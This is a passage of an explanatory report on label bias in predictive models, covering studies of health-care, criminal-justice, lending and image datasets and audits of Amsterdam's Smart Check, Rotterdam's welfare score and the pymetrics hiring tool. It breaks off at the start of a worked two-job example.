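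| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients, but almost as good at finding those with avoidable costs, which such a programme has the best chance of reducing. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

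The study covers one product at one hospital and compares only two racial groups. Its main measure of illness comes from medical records. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap is larger than the measured one, and a model trained to predict chronic conditions still has some label bias.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is good evidence that the problem wasn't limited to one hospital, although the company was checking its own product. The article describes a plan to build the improvement into a later version, so the 84% is a test result, not a measured change in patients' care.

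Later researchers have mostly reused the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, a synthetic copy designed to protect patients' privacy. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses a different measure of how much the two groups' data differ. Among high-risk patients, the difference was clear when the label was cost but disappeared when the label was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, it remained with either label. This result supports the original analysis but can't show whether other hospitals have the same problem.

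### When more inputs make predictions worse

An input can improve a model's predictions of the recorded outcome while making its predictions of the true outcome worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Because the model is trained to predict the recorded outcome, it won't learn to ignore such an input. This is a problem for the common rule of giving a model every available input, which assumes the model can ignore the useless ones.

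For example, suppose the average person in each of two neighbourhoods commits 30 minor offences over some period. Police catch one offence in five in the heavily policed neighbourhood and one in ten in the other. If one person from each neighbourhood has four arrests from that period, the person from the heavily policed neighbourhood has committed about 20 offences and the other about 40. Assume that in the next period each person's number of offences moves halfway back towards the average.

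| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 4 | 4 |
| Past offences | 20 | 40 |
| Expected future offences | 25 | 35 |
| Expected future arrests | 5 | 3.5 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives the two people the same score. Adding their neighbourhoods improves its predictions of rearrest, because the first person is more likely to be arrested again. But the model now ranks that person as the greater risk, although the second will probably commit more offences.

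Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a condition for leaving an input out. Compare people who are alike on all the other inputs. If the extra input rises with the recorded outcome but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse, including it makes predictions of the true outcome worse. The same holds if it has no relationship with the true outcome. This version of the rule assumes that the model's prediction changes in a straight line as the input changes. In that case, their general formula reduces to

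change in average squared error = v × (c² − 2ct)

where v is how much the input varies among otherwise similar people, c is how much the recorded outcome rises with each unit of the input, and t is how much the true outcome rises. If c is 0.3 and t is 0.2, the bracket is 0.09 − 0.12, so the input helps. If t is 0.1, it is 0.09 − 0.06, so the input does harm even though it points in the right direction. In general, an input does harm if its relationship with the true outcome is less than half as strong as its relationship with the record. The opposite-signs rule therefore catches only the clearest cases.

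The usual advice holds if the label's errors are unrelated to the inputs. An error with the same average for everyone shifts all predictions equally, so extra inputs still help, or at least do no harm. But we can calculate only c from the data, not t, because nobody has recorded the true outcome.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two models using 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. The simple model predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and the fuller model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since actual reoffending was unknown, they simulated it under different assumptions. The simple model predicted reoffending better if, among people of the same age and arrest record, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend. The fuller model did better if people arrested in those areas were sufficiently more likely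 to reoffend. The arrest data can't show which assumption is right.

In health care, the data released by Obermeyer and colleagues include both cost and later illness, so models trained to predict cost can be checked against illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two such models, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past costs, age, sex and race. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year. So even a team that has to keep a bad label can improve its results by removing inputs. However, the comparison doesn't show which of the 22 inputs made the larger model's selections worse, and the commercial product had already left out race.

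In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) propose a way to choose a model's inputs to reduce the effect of biased labels. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's, each by an average of up to 2.5 points. One set of inputs was a general numerical summary of the application documents, produced by a language model. The other was a list of 396 items that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades and work experience.

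Models given the general summary, with or without the 396 items, predicted the biased scores better, while the model given only the 396 items predicted the original scores better. When the bias was largest, the model given only the general summary admitted almost no women in its top 20% of applicants.

This works well here because staff had based their scores almost entirely on information on the list, and because the added bias depended only on sex. In another simulation, Isley and colleagues added a bias in favour of economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men. Since undergraduate subject was on the list, the model could learn this bias, and the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew.

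### Correcting the label, and what this assumes

The most direct remedy is to train the model on a better recorded outcome, as in the health care study. This assumes that errors in the new outcome differ less between groups than errors in the old one. Whether that is true of arrests may depend on the offence. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite limited evidence that uneven enforcement has little effect on arrests for violent crime. For drug crime, surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Arrests for violent crime may therefore be a less biased label, but most arrests are for lesser offences, so a model would have fewer cases to learn from.

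If the true outcome is too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small group. Even a sample too small for training can show which inputs do harm, as long as it is random, which avoids the problem of selective labels. Researchers can also flip correct labels on purpose to see how the errors affect a model, but this doesn't measure how many labels are wrong in a real dataset.

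Another approach is to keep the recorded outcome and model its errors. In the opening example, someone who knew that police catch 60% of offenders in group A and 30% in group B could divide the recorded rates, 6% and 3%, by 0.6 and 0.3 to get the correct 10% for both. But someone who believed that police catch half the offenders in each group would get 12% and 6%. Both assumptions fit the police file perfectly, so the catch rates have to come from another source.

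*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) applies this idea to diabetes. It uses data from an American health survey that asks people whether they have a diagnosis and measures their blood sugar. Earlier research estimated that 29% of uninsured people with diabetes don't know they have it, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If 10% of each group had diabetes, only 7.1% of the uninsured and 8.4% of the insured would have a diagnosis.

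An ordinary model trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk, especially for uninsured people. Leaving out insurance status helped, as the work on "kitchen sink" models would suggest. Mikhaeil and colleagues did better by keeping it and modelling how diagnosis happens. They assumed that each person has an underlying severity of diabetes, that nobody has a false diagnosis, and that uninsured people need more severe symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them. They used the outside research to set the two thresholds. Their predictions were well calibrated against the blood tests for both groups.

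Mikhaeil and colleagues also tried the method on simulated arrests, where it predicted offending nearly as well as a model trained on the true outcome. But they had given it close to the correct values for two things that can't be learned from arrest data: how offending varies with neighbourhood policing, and how strongly arrests depend on offending. When they gave it a wrong value for the first, the model's errors again differed systematically between neighbourhoods. They acknowledge that the true crime rate can't be measured. The method is therefore much more convincing for diabetes, where a blood test can check the answer.

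*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) points out that error rates can also change with the decision a model informs. For example, patients who join a care programme see nurses more often, so staff may record more of their illnesses. A single correction for all patients would then be wrong. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) lets developers write assumptions about label errors into a model as explicit rules, such as that the labels are always correct for one group. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but not more likely to be true. Correcting labels by group may require the model to use race or another protected characteristic, which Mikhaeil and colleagues warn may be unlawful.

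When nobody knows the error rates in the recorded outcome, a *sensitivity analysis* can show how high they would have to be to change a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues did this for COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS appeared well calibrated for Black and white defendants, but the data recorded rearrest rather than reoffending itself. They asked how many white defendants would need to have reoffended without being caught for COMPAS to fail the same calibration test.

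The answer was 20 hidden reoffenders if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10, and 30 with a limit on how many could share a score. The rearrest data therefore provide little assurance that COMPAS is calibrated for actual reoffending, though these are worst cases and don't show that it is miscalibrated. The analysis assumes no false arrests and, to keep the main calculation simple, a complete record for Black defendants. The second assumption can be relaxed, in which case the hidden cases represent the extra share of white reoffenders whom police miss.

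Assuming so little can make the ranges very wide. COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants when measured against rearrest. If another 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, which would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. Knowing which people are likely to escape arrest would narrow the range, and Fogliato and colleagues suggest that surveys in which people report their own offences could help.

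They also found that undetected offences could account for an apparent bias in a risk score they built from Pennsylvania sentencing data. The score seemed to overestimate the risk for white offenders. Of 31,607 white offenders, 13,552 had a recorded new offence. If another 1,001 had reoffended without being caught, which is only 6.9% of all white reoffenders, the score could have been well calibrated. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrest record could have introduced a bias.

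## Does it help to remove race and sex from the data, or to add more people from a missing group?

Correcting a biased label usually takes outside knowledge of how wrong it is, so many organisations try something simpler. They delete the columns for race and sex, which computer scientists call *fairness through unawareness*, or they collect more data on an underrepresented group. Either approach can help or backfire. Deletion changes little when the model can infer the group from the other inputs. When it can't, the result depends on whether the errors are in the outcomes or in the inputs. Adding people helps mainly when the model needs a different rule for their group and their labels are right.

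### How the other inputs restore a deleted column

In a hypothetical town, a river separates north from south and a railway separates east from west. Each quarter has 100 residents from two groups, A and B.

| | West | East | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 A, 90 B | 90 A, 10 B | 100 A, 100 B |
| South | 90 A, 10 B | 10 A, 90 B | 100 A, 100 B |
| Total | 100 A, 100 B | 100 A, 100 B | 200 A, 200 B |

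Knowing only that someone lives in the north doesn't help you guess their group, and neither does knowing only that they live in the east. Knowing both lets you guess correctly 90% of the time, a proxy strength of 0.90. An officer who checked the two columns one at a time would therefore pass both.

Now suppose a lender's staff approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B, purely because of their group. A model is trained on these decisions without a group column. Staff approved 58% of applicants (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40%) in the quarters where group A is the majority, and 42% in the other two. If the model learns these rates, its average score is 56.4% for group A and 43.6% for group B, so almost two-thirds of the 20-point gap remains. To learn them, the model must capture how the two inputs interact. A plain logistic regression, which only adds up a separate contribution from each input, would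 give everyone 50%.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the general rule as

P(y | x) = sum over groups a of P(y | x, a) × P(a | x)

where y is the label, x is the inputs and a is the group. In words, a model without the column averages the predictions it would make for each group, weighted by how likely the person is to belong to each. If the inputs all but identify the group, one weight is close to 1 and deletion changes almost nothing. If they reveal nothing, everyone with the same inputs gets the same blend.

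In most datasets, information about race or sex comes from many weak clues, such as the websites in a browsing history. Given enough of them, a model trained without the race or sex column is essentially equivalent to one trained with it, according to *Classification*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness in machine learning. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that removing the sex column from Adult, a set of American census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000, left both accuracy and the disparity between men and women almost unchanged. This is unsurprising, since another column in Adult lists some people as "husband" or "wife".

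### Errors in the outcomes and errors in the inputs

When the other inputs don't reveal a person's group, deleting race or sex from the data changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. In the next example, a lender approves anyone with at least an 84% chance of repaying. The invented figures cover applicants with three years' work experience, and nothing else in the file indicates their sex. In the file with biased records, women actually repay 90% of their loans, but staff recorded their late payments more strictly than men's.

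| | Accurate records | Biased records |
|---|---|---|
| Men's recorded repayment | 80% | 86% |
| Women's recorded repayment | 90% | 78% |
| **With the sex column** | Women approved, men refused | Men approved, women refused |
| **Without it, training data 80% men** | 82%: all refused | 84.4%: all approved |
| **Without it, equal numbers** | 85%: all approved | 82%: all refused |

When the records are accurate, deleting the sex column leads the model to deny loans to women who would have repaid them, but deleting it protects women if the recorded labels are biased against them.

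Knowing a person's group can help when an input contains errors, because a model can correct them only if it knows whom they affect. In a simulation from Google PAIR, an interviewer overrates college applicants from richer families, but college grades don't depend on income. Adding household income lets the model correct for the interviewer's bias, which makes it fairer and more accurate. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of managers whose ratings predict future sales for men but not for women. A model that knows each person's sex can learn to ignore the ratings for women.

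In criminal justice, leaving sex out of the data can harm women. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that women are usually less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal records. A score that ignores sex therefore overestimates women's risk, and judges may treat them too harshly. Wisconsin has adopted separate tools for men and women for this reason. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) makes the same point and adds that including group membership typically corrects such errors. This argument assumes that criminal records miss about the same share of women's offending as of men's.

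Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found that leaving race and sex out of a risk model hurt women and helped Black borrowers. They examined 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. The platform shared the inputs to its risk scores but not the scores themselves, so they trained a substitute model on those inputs, without race or sex. The model overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Women therefore paid more than their repayment justified, and Black borrowers paid less. The lender's annual return was 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men.

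Adding race and sex to the data would have raised women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points and lowered Black applicants' by 3 points. The model's AUC barely changed, from 0.665 to 0.667, so a team that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed these effects. Coots and colleagues had to infer sex from first names, and race from surnames and addresses. They also had repayment data only for people who got a loan.

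INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* reports a larger effect in a simulation on loan data from the lender Home Credit. Withholding gender raised discrimination about 2.8 times, as measured by how often approvals in each group were correct. A separate model could guess gender from the other inputs with up to 91% accuracy, and using those guesses removed almost 70% of the discrimination. So a model trained to predict repayment doesn't necessarily extract all the information about gender in its inputs.

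Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, defend removing race and sex from the data. Many different models can predict about equally well, so a model without these columns may lose hardly any accuracy and treat groups more equally. They consider logistic regression especially risky when it includes such a column, because it applies one fixed penalty to every member of the disadvantaged group. For example, a penalty of 0.4 in log-odds, the scale on which the model adds up its inputs, lowers a 95% chance only to 93% but a 55% chance to 45%, which is below a threshold of 50%. If many people are near the threshold, a modest difference in average outcomes can lead to a large difference in decisions.

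Höltgen and Oliver give the practical example of an Austrian algorithm that used gender to help allocate job training to unemployed people. They found that a version without gender would have performed as well and been fairer. Officials had defended the algorithm by saying that it reflected people's actual chances in the labour market.

This doesn't contradict the lending results, because the two papers measure fairness differently. Höltgen and Oliver compare the rates of favourable decisions, which is what the demographic parity difference measures. Coots and colleagues check whether scores match repayment. Deleting a column can bring approval rates closer together while making the scores less accurate for one group.

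Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, tested deletion on four policy problems. They measured how evenly each model found the cases that needed attention across groups. Deletion narrowed the gap between groups somewhat for school dropout in El Salvador, where it also moderately reduced precision, and for classroom fundraising in the United States. It did not change the gap for housing inspections in San Jose, and it slightly widened the gap in a Kansas mental health programme, the only one of the four problems where the deleted column was race.

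Deleting the column helped in the two problems with the fewest inputs, 220 and 319, but not in the two with 1,657 and 3,465. We would expect this if having more inputs makes it possible to reconstruct more of the deleted column, although four cases are too few to be sure. The only methods that consistently removed the gaps set a separate score threshold for each group, which requires knowing each person's group.

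Including race by default can also do harm. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) describes clinical models in which adding race made predictions worse for some groups, including Black men. Predictions for men whose recorded race was "other" would have had 5.6% less error if they had reported any other race. The paper recommends using race in a clinical model only when there is evidence that it improves predictions, but collecting it regardless, because it is needed to compare a model's errors between racial groups.

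American law generally favours leaving race and sex out of the data. In 2019, the federal housing department proposed a rule that would have shielded housing algorithms from some discrimination claims if they used neither protected characteristics nor close proxies for them (Xiang, 2021, *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*). The final rule dropped this protection, but Xiang reports that fear of liability still discourages companies from measuring bias.

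### Removing people, flipping labels and weakening proxies

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) damaged training data in controlled ways to see which kind of damage matters most. They used seven datasets, one of them with two groupings. None of the models used the group column as an input, so the experiments also show what can happen after that column is deleted.

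- **Underrepresentation.** They removed a share u of the disadvantaged group's training records, with u set to 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1.
- **Label bias.** They flipped a share f of that group's positive labels to negative, so f = P(label now negative | label was positive, disadvantaged group). They used the same four values.
- **Proxies.** To weaken the proxies, they repeatedly removed the input most correlated with the group. To strengthen them, in a separate test of their bias measures, they added an artificial input, x = s + v, where s is the group and v is random noise.

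They ran every experiment ten times. The table shows the average equal opportunity gap, which is positive when the model favours the advantaged group. The models are neural networks for the two image datasets and logistic regression for the rest.

| Dataset: prediction, groups | Proxy strength | No damage | 80% removed | All removed | 20% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables: employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
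| COMPAS: no new offence, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| German: good credit risk, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Fitzpatrick17k: skin condition, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Adult: high income, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Crime: low-crime community, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult: high income, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
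| NIH: disease on chest X-ray, sex | >0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |

On Adult, removing 80% of the women from training hardly changed the gap between men and women. Flipping 20% of women's positive labels did as much harm as removing every woman. Flipping all of women's positive labels cut the share of high-earning women the model found from 53% to 5%, but it still found 60% of high-earning men. The model had no sex column, so it could treat women this differently only because its other inputs were correlated with sex.

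In COMPAS, the other inputs reveal much less about race, and the gap barely changed even when every positive label for Black defendants was wrong. The model couldn't easily tell the groups apart, so the false labels affected both. The share of non-reoffenders it correctly identified fell from 85% to 22% for white defendants and from 68% to 7% for Black defendants. The difference stayed at around 15 points, but white non-reoffenders became about three times as likely as Black ones to be correctly identified, up from 1.25 times.

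Jones and Glocker found a similar pattern in medical images when they relabelled 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy. Proxy strength ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. Where it was below 0.9, accuracy didn't fall significantly, because the mislabelled group could benefit from the other group's correct labels. Where it was higher, the mislabelled group's accuracy dropped. Weak proxies therefore spread label errors over everyone, which does little harm if there are few errors but a lot if there are many, as in COMPAS.

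Weakening the proxies also helped in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments. As they removed revealing inputs from Adult, flipping labels widened the gap between men and women by less. For marital status, removing only the most revealing input sharply reduced the gap that existed before any labels were flipped. Removing inputs made almost no difference on Folktables, where the proxies were already weak.

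### How far to trust these results

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasise underrepresentation in training data. They call their test sets "unbiased", but according to a footnote, these are random samples of the original data. If police recorded reoffending unevenly in COMPAS, the test labels contain the same errors. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding bias to data with an unknown amount of existing bias, and the gaps in the "no damage" column may be wrong.

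The percentages also make the removals look more drastic than they were. Adult has more than 45,000 records, so over 2,000 women remained for training after 80% were removed. The same cut would leave only eight women in the files of an employer that started with 40. Removing the whole group did matter in some cases. With a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, the gap between men and women on Adult rose from 0.10 to 0.30 when the training data included no women. The gap in accuracy also grew by a few points for the two image datasets.

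Their most surprising claim is that it may be better to leave a group out of training if its labels are even slightly biased. With 20% of positive labels flipped, omitting the group reduced the average gap in six of the eight comparisons. But in seven of the eight, the change was no larger than its standard deviation across runs. An average of ten runs varies less than a single run, so some of these changes may be real, but the evidence for a general rule is weak.

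The one clear case is marital status on Adult, where leaving unmarried people out of the training data reduced the gap by 0.13 (standard deviation 0.06), though it already reduced the gap by 0.07 when no labels were flipped. A likely reason is that 45% of married people in the data have high incomes, compared with 7% of the others. A model trained only on married people predicts high incomes more often, so it correctly identifies more of the unmarried high earners.

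### When more people do help

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of work by students who are learning English, explains why small groups can lose out. During training, each group pulls on the model in proportion to its share of the examples:

total pull = sum over groups g of (n_g / n) × pull of group g

where n_g is the number of examples from group g and n is the total. If high-scoring English learners make up 1% of the examples, they contribute 1% of the average. This does little harm if the other 99% pull the model towards a rule that also suits them. It matters when they need a different rule. For instance, a model that has rarely seen a good answer in a learner's English may treat learners' phrasing as a sign of a bad answer.

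Face analysis is the best-known example of the problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru in which commercial programs struggled to classify the gender of dark-skinned people. They call the shortage of dark-skinned faces in popular datasets only a potential cause. Outsiders who test a commercial program can't check this by retraining it with more of those faces.

*Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) comes closer to such a test by training face recognition models on half of the people from one ethnic group. Keeping the most representative half instead of the least representative half changed accuracy for the African group by nearly three percentage points. For the African and Indian groups, a well-chosen half could do about as well as the full dataset, so the choice of people can matter as much as their number.

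*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) also found that group size alone explains little about how well a model performs for each group. Its models predicted patients' age, sex and race from images of tissue. Balancing the groups in training slightly lowered the average AUC, from 0.828 to 0.822 for sex and from 0.662 to 0.644 for race. White patients had more training cases than Black patients but lower AUCs. This is only indirect evidence about diagnosis, because a model that predicts disease may need other information from the images.

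Two differences probably explain much of the disagreement. First, a face recognition model has to tell apart people within a group, so it needs examples of how their faces vary. In the Adult dataset, more education and longer working hours go with higher income for both sexes, so a rule learned mostly from men still works fairly well for women. Second, the labels differ. In face recognition, the label is who the person is, which leaves little room for prejudice, so adding people usually adds correct information. In police or personnel files, adding people can give the model more biased decisions to learn from.

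The last row of the lending table shows both possibilities. With accurate records, raising women's share of the training data to half lifts the blended repayment rate from 82% to 85%, and women get their loans. Men with an 80% chance of repaying also get loans, which costs the lender money, a side effect that INSEAD Knowledge also describes. With biased records, the same step lowers the rate from 84.4% to 82%, and nobody gets a loan. A lender with a few hundred carefully checked records on women might therefore do better to keep them for testing, as Ceccon and colleagues advise, to find out whether its training records are accurate or biased.

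## What has been found in systems used on real people?

Amsterdam took unusual care over Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for closer investigation. The city tested the model for bias and corrected it, but new biases appeared when it tried the model on live applications in 2023. Few public bodies have let outsiders follow a model through all these stages. Less is known about a similar model that Rotterdam never tested for bias. Researchers have examined one American hiring product using the vendor's own records, and another is the subject of an undecided lawsuit.

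### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Staff in Amsterdam review welfare applications and pass doubtful ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city built a model called Smart Check to take over the initial review. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes testing the model over eight months. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports notes that a council of welfare recipients consulted by the city sharply criticised the project.

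The model scored each application on 15 inputs and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The city's public description of the model, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists information about address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The inputs did not include an applicant's sex or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some inputs could be proxies for them.

The training data came from past investigations, and the label was whether staff had judged an application "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this judgement was open to interpretation. If staff wrongly judged foreigners' applications investigation-worthy more often than other applications, the data had label bias.

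Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
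| Share flagged among applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model by the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse by the fourth. The measures can give conflicting results because the groups' base rates differ. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants counted as investigation-worthy. In the city's ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, so the table is better for comparing groups than for judging anyone's actual risk of an investigation.

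The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly, and rejected the fourth as too narrowly concerned with efficiency. But the second measure also has a weakness, because a group with fewer blameless applicants has fewer people the model can wrongly flag. If the city had brought the non-Dutch figure down to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of blameless non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26% of blameless Dutch ones.

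By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemed slightly less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. Overall, Lighthouse Reports found that the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

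### The correction and the live pilot

The city tried to remove the bias by *reweighting* the training data, which means making some examples count more than others. Suppose the data include 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labeled "investigation-worthy", and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label. If each of the 40 labeled Western applicants counts as 1.25 people and each of the other 60 as 0.83, the labeled and unlabeled groups each add up to about 50. Counting each labeled non-Western applicant as 0.83 and each unlabeled one as 1.25 gives the same totals. Nationality then has no overall relationship with the label, so inputs that merely reveal nationality are less useful for predicting the label.

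Reweighting is a sensible correction if caseworkers had labelled non-Western applicants too harshly, but it makes the model less accurate if the labels reflected a real difference between the groups. The training data can't show which is true.

On the past applications, reweighting removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and the model looked substantially fairer than the caseworkers. The city did not try to correct the other gaps. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, as did the difference in how often flags were wrong. When groups' true rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't equalise all these measures at once, but a more accurate one could narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed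 in that situation.

The city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications for about three months in the summer of 2023. The table shows which people each process was more likely to flag wrongly.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Much smaller gap | Men |
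| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city shelved it in late November 2023.

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating, but only 7% of ordinary applications are. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44. Multiplying these odds by 7/93 to adjust for the lower base rate gives a chance of only about 9%. An office that read the score as a 56% chance would investigate far too many people.

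A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The pilot came more than a year after the last of the test applications, so the applicants or the investigators' standards may have changed. The trial was also short, so chance may have played a part. The pilot's biases matched the direction of the caseworkers' earlier biases, which may be a coincidence. The model had completely replaced the caseworkers' initial review, so the city couldn't compare the two on applications from the same summer.

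The errors are also uncertain. A "wrong" flag means that an investigator disagreed with the model, and investigators can be biased too. According to the Algorithm Register, an application that the model did not flag reached an investigator only if another member of staff referred it. Many of the model's misses may therefore never have been found, which is the selective labels problem again.

The register entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, lists the model as "out of use". But it still contains the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judges applications better than staff do. The tests on past applications supported the first claim, but the pilot didn't support either.

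Outsiders also couldn't check some of the evidence themselves. Because of data protection law, the city ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on the individual records itself and shared only totals. The city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report, though the overall results were similar. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that the city had altered the numbers.

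### Rotterdam's untested model

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam gave welfare recipients a risk score and investigated those with the highest scores. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and Wired later obtained the code, training data and model, and found that the model appeared to discriminate by sex and language skill. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that people with limited Dutch were at a disadvantage.

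Language skill is a proxy for ethnicity, but it could also affect the outcome directly. Someone who struggles with Dutch may make more mistakes on official forms. If the records don't distinguish honest mistakes from attempts to cheat, a model trained on them will give high scores to people who mainly need help with the form.

Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. CNAF, a French social security agency with a similar system, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Rotterdam's audit office had found that awareness of ethical principles for algorithms was not yet widespread in the city, according to answers to parliamentary questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The city replied that its algorithm only estimated the risk of fraud and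 did not detect it. That is a fair description of a risk score, but the distinction makes little difference to someone who is investigated because of their score.

### A hiring tool that passed overall

The largest study of a deployed hiring tool concerns pymetrics, an American vendor that screened job applicants through online games. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor supplied the data but had no right to edit or veto the research.

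The games measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role, whom the employer had chosen as examples, from random people in its database. The label was therefore whether someone belonged to this group, but the employer wanted to know whether an applicant would do the job well. If past hiring had kept good candidates out of the role, their absence could affect what the model learned.

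The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Employers were unlikely to consider the rest, since each position attracted 2,404 applications on average.

American regulators use the *four-fifths rule* to decide which selection processes deserve a closer look. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

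A tool has *adverse impact* if the ratio of one group's recommendation rate to the highest group's rate is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, so the tool did not show adverse impact by this test, as the company's own researchers had found.

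However, the American rules apply to each job separately. An invented example with two jobs shows why this matters.

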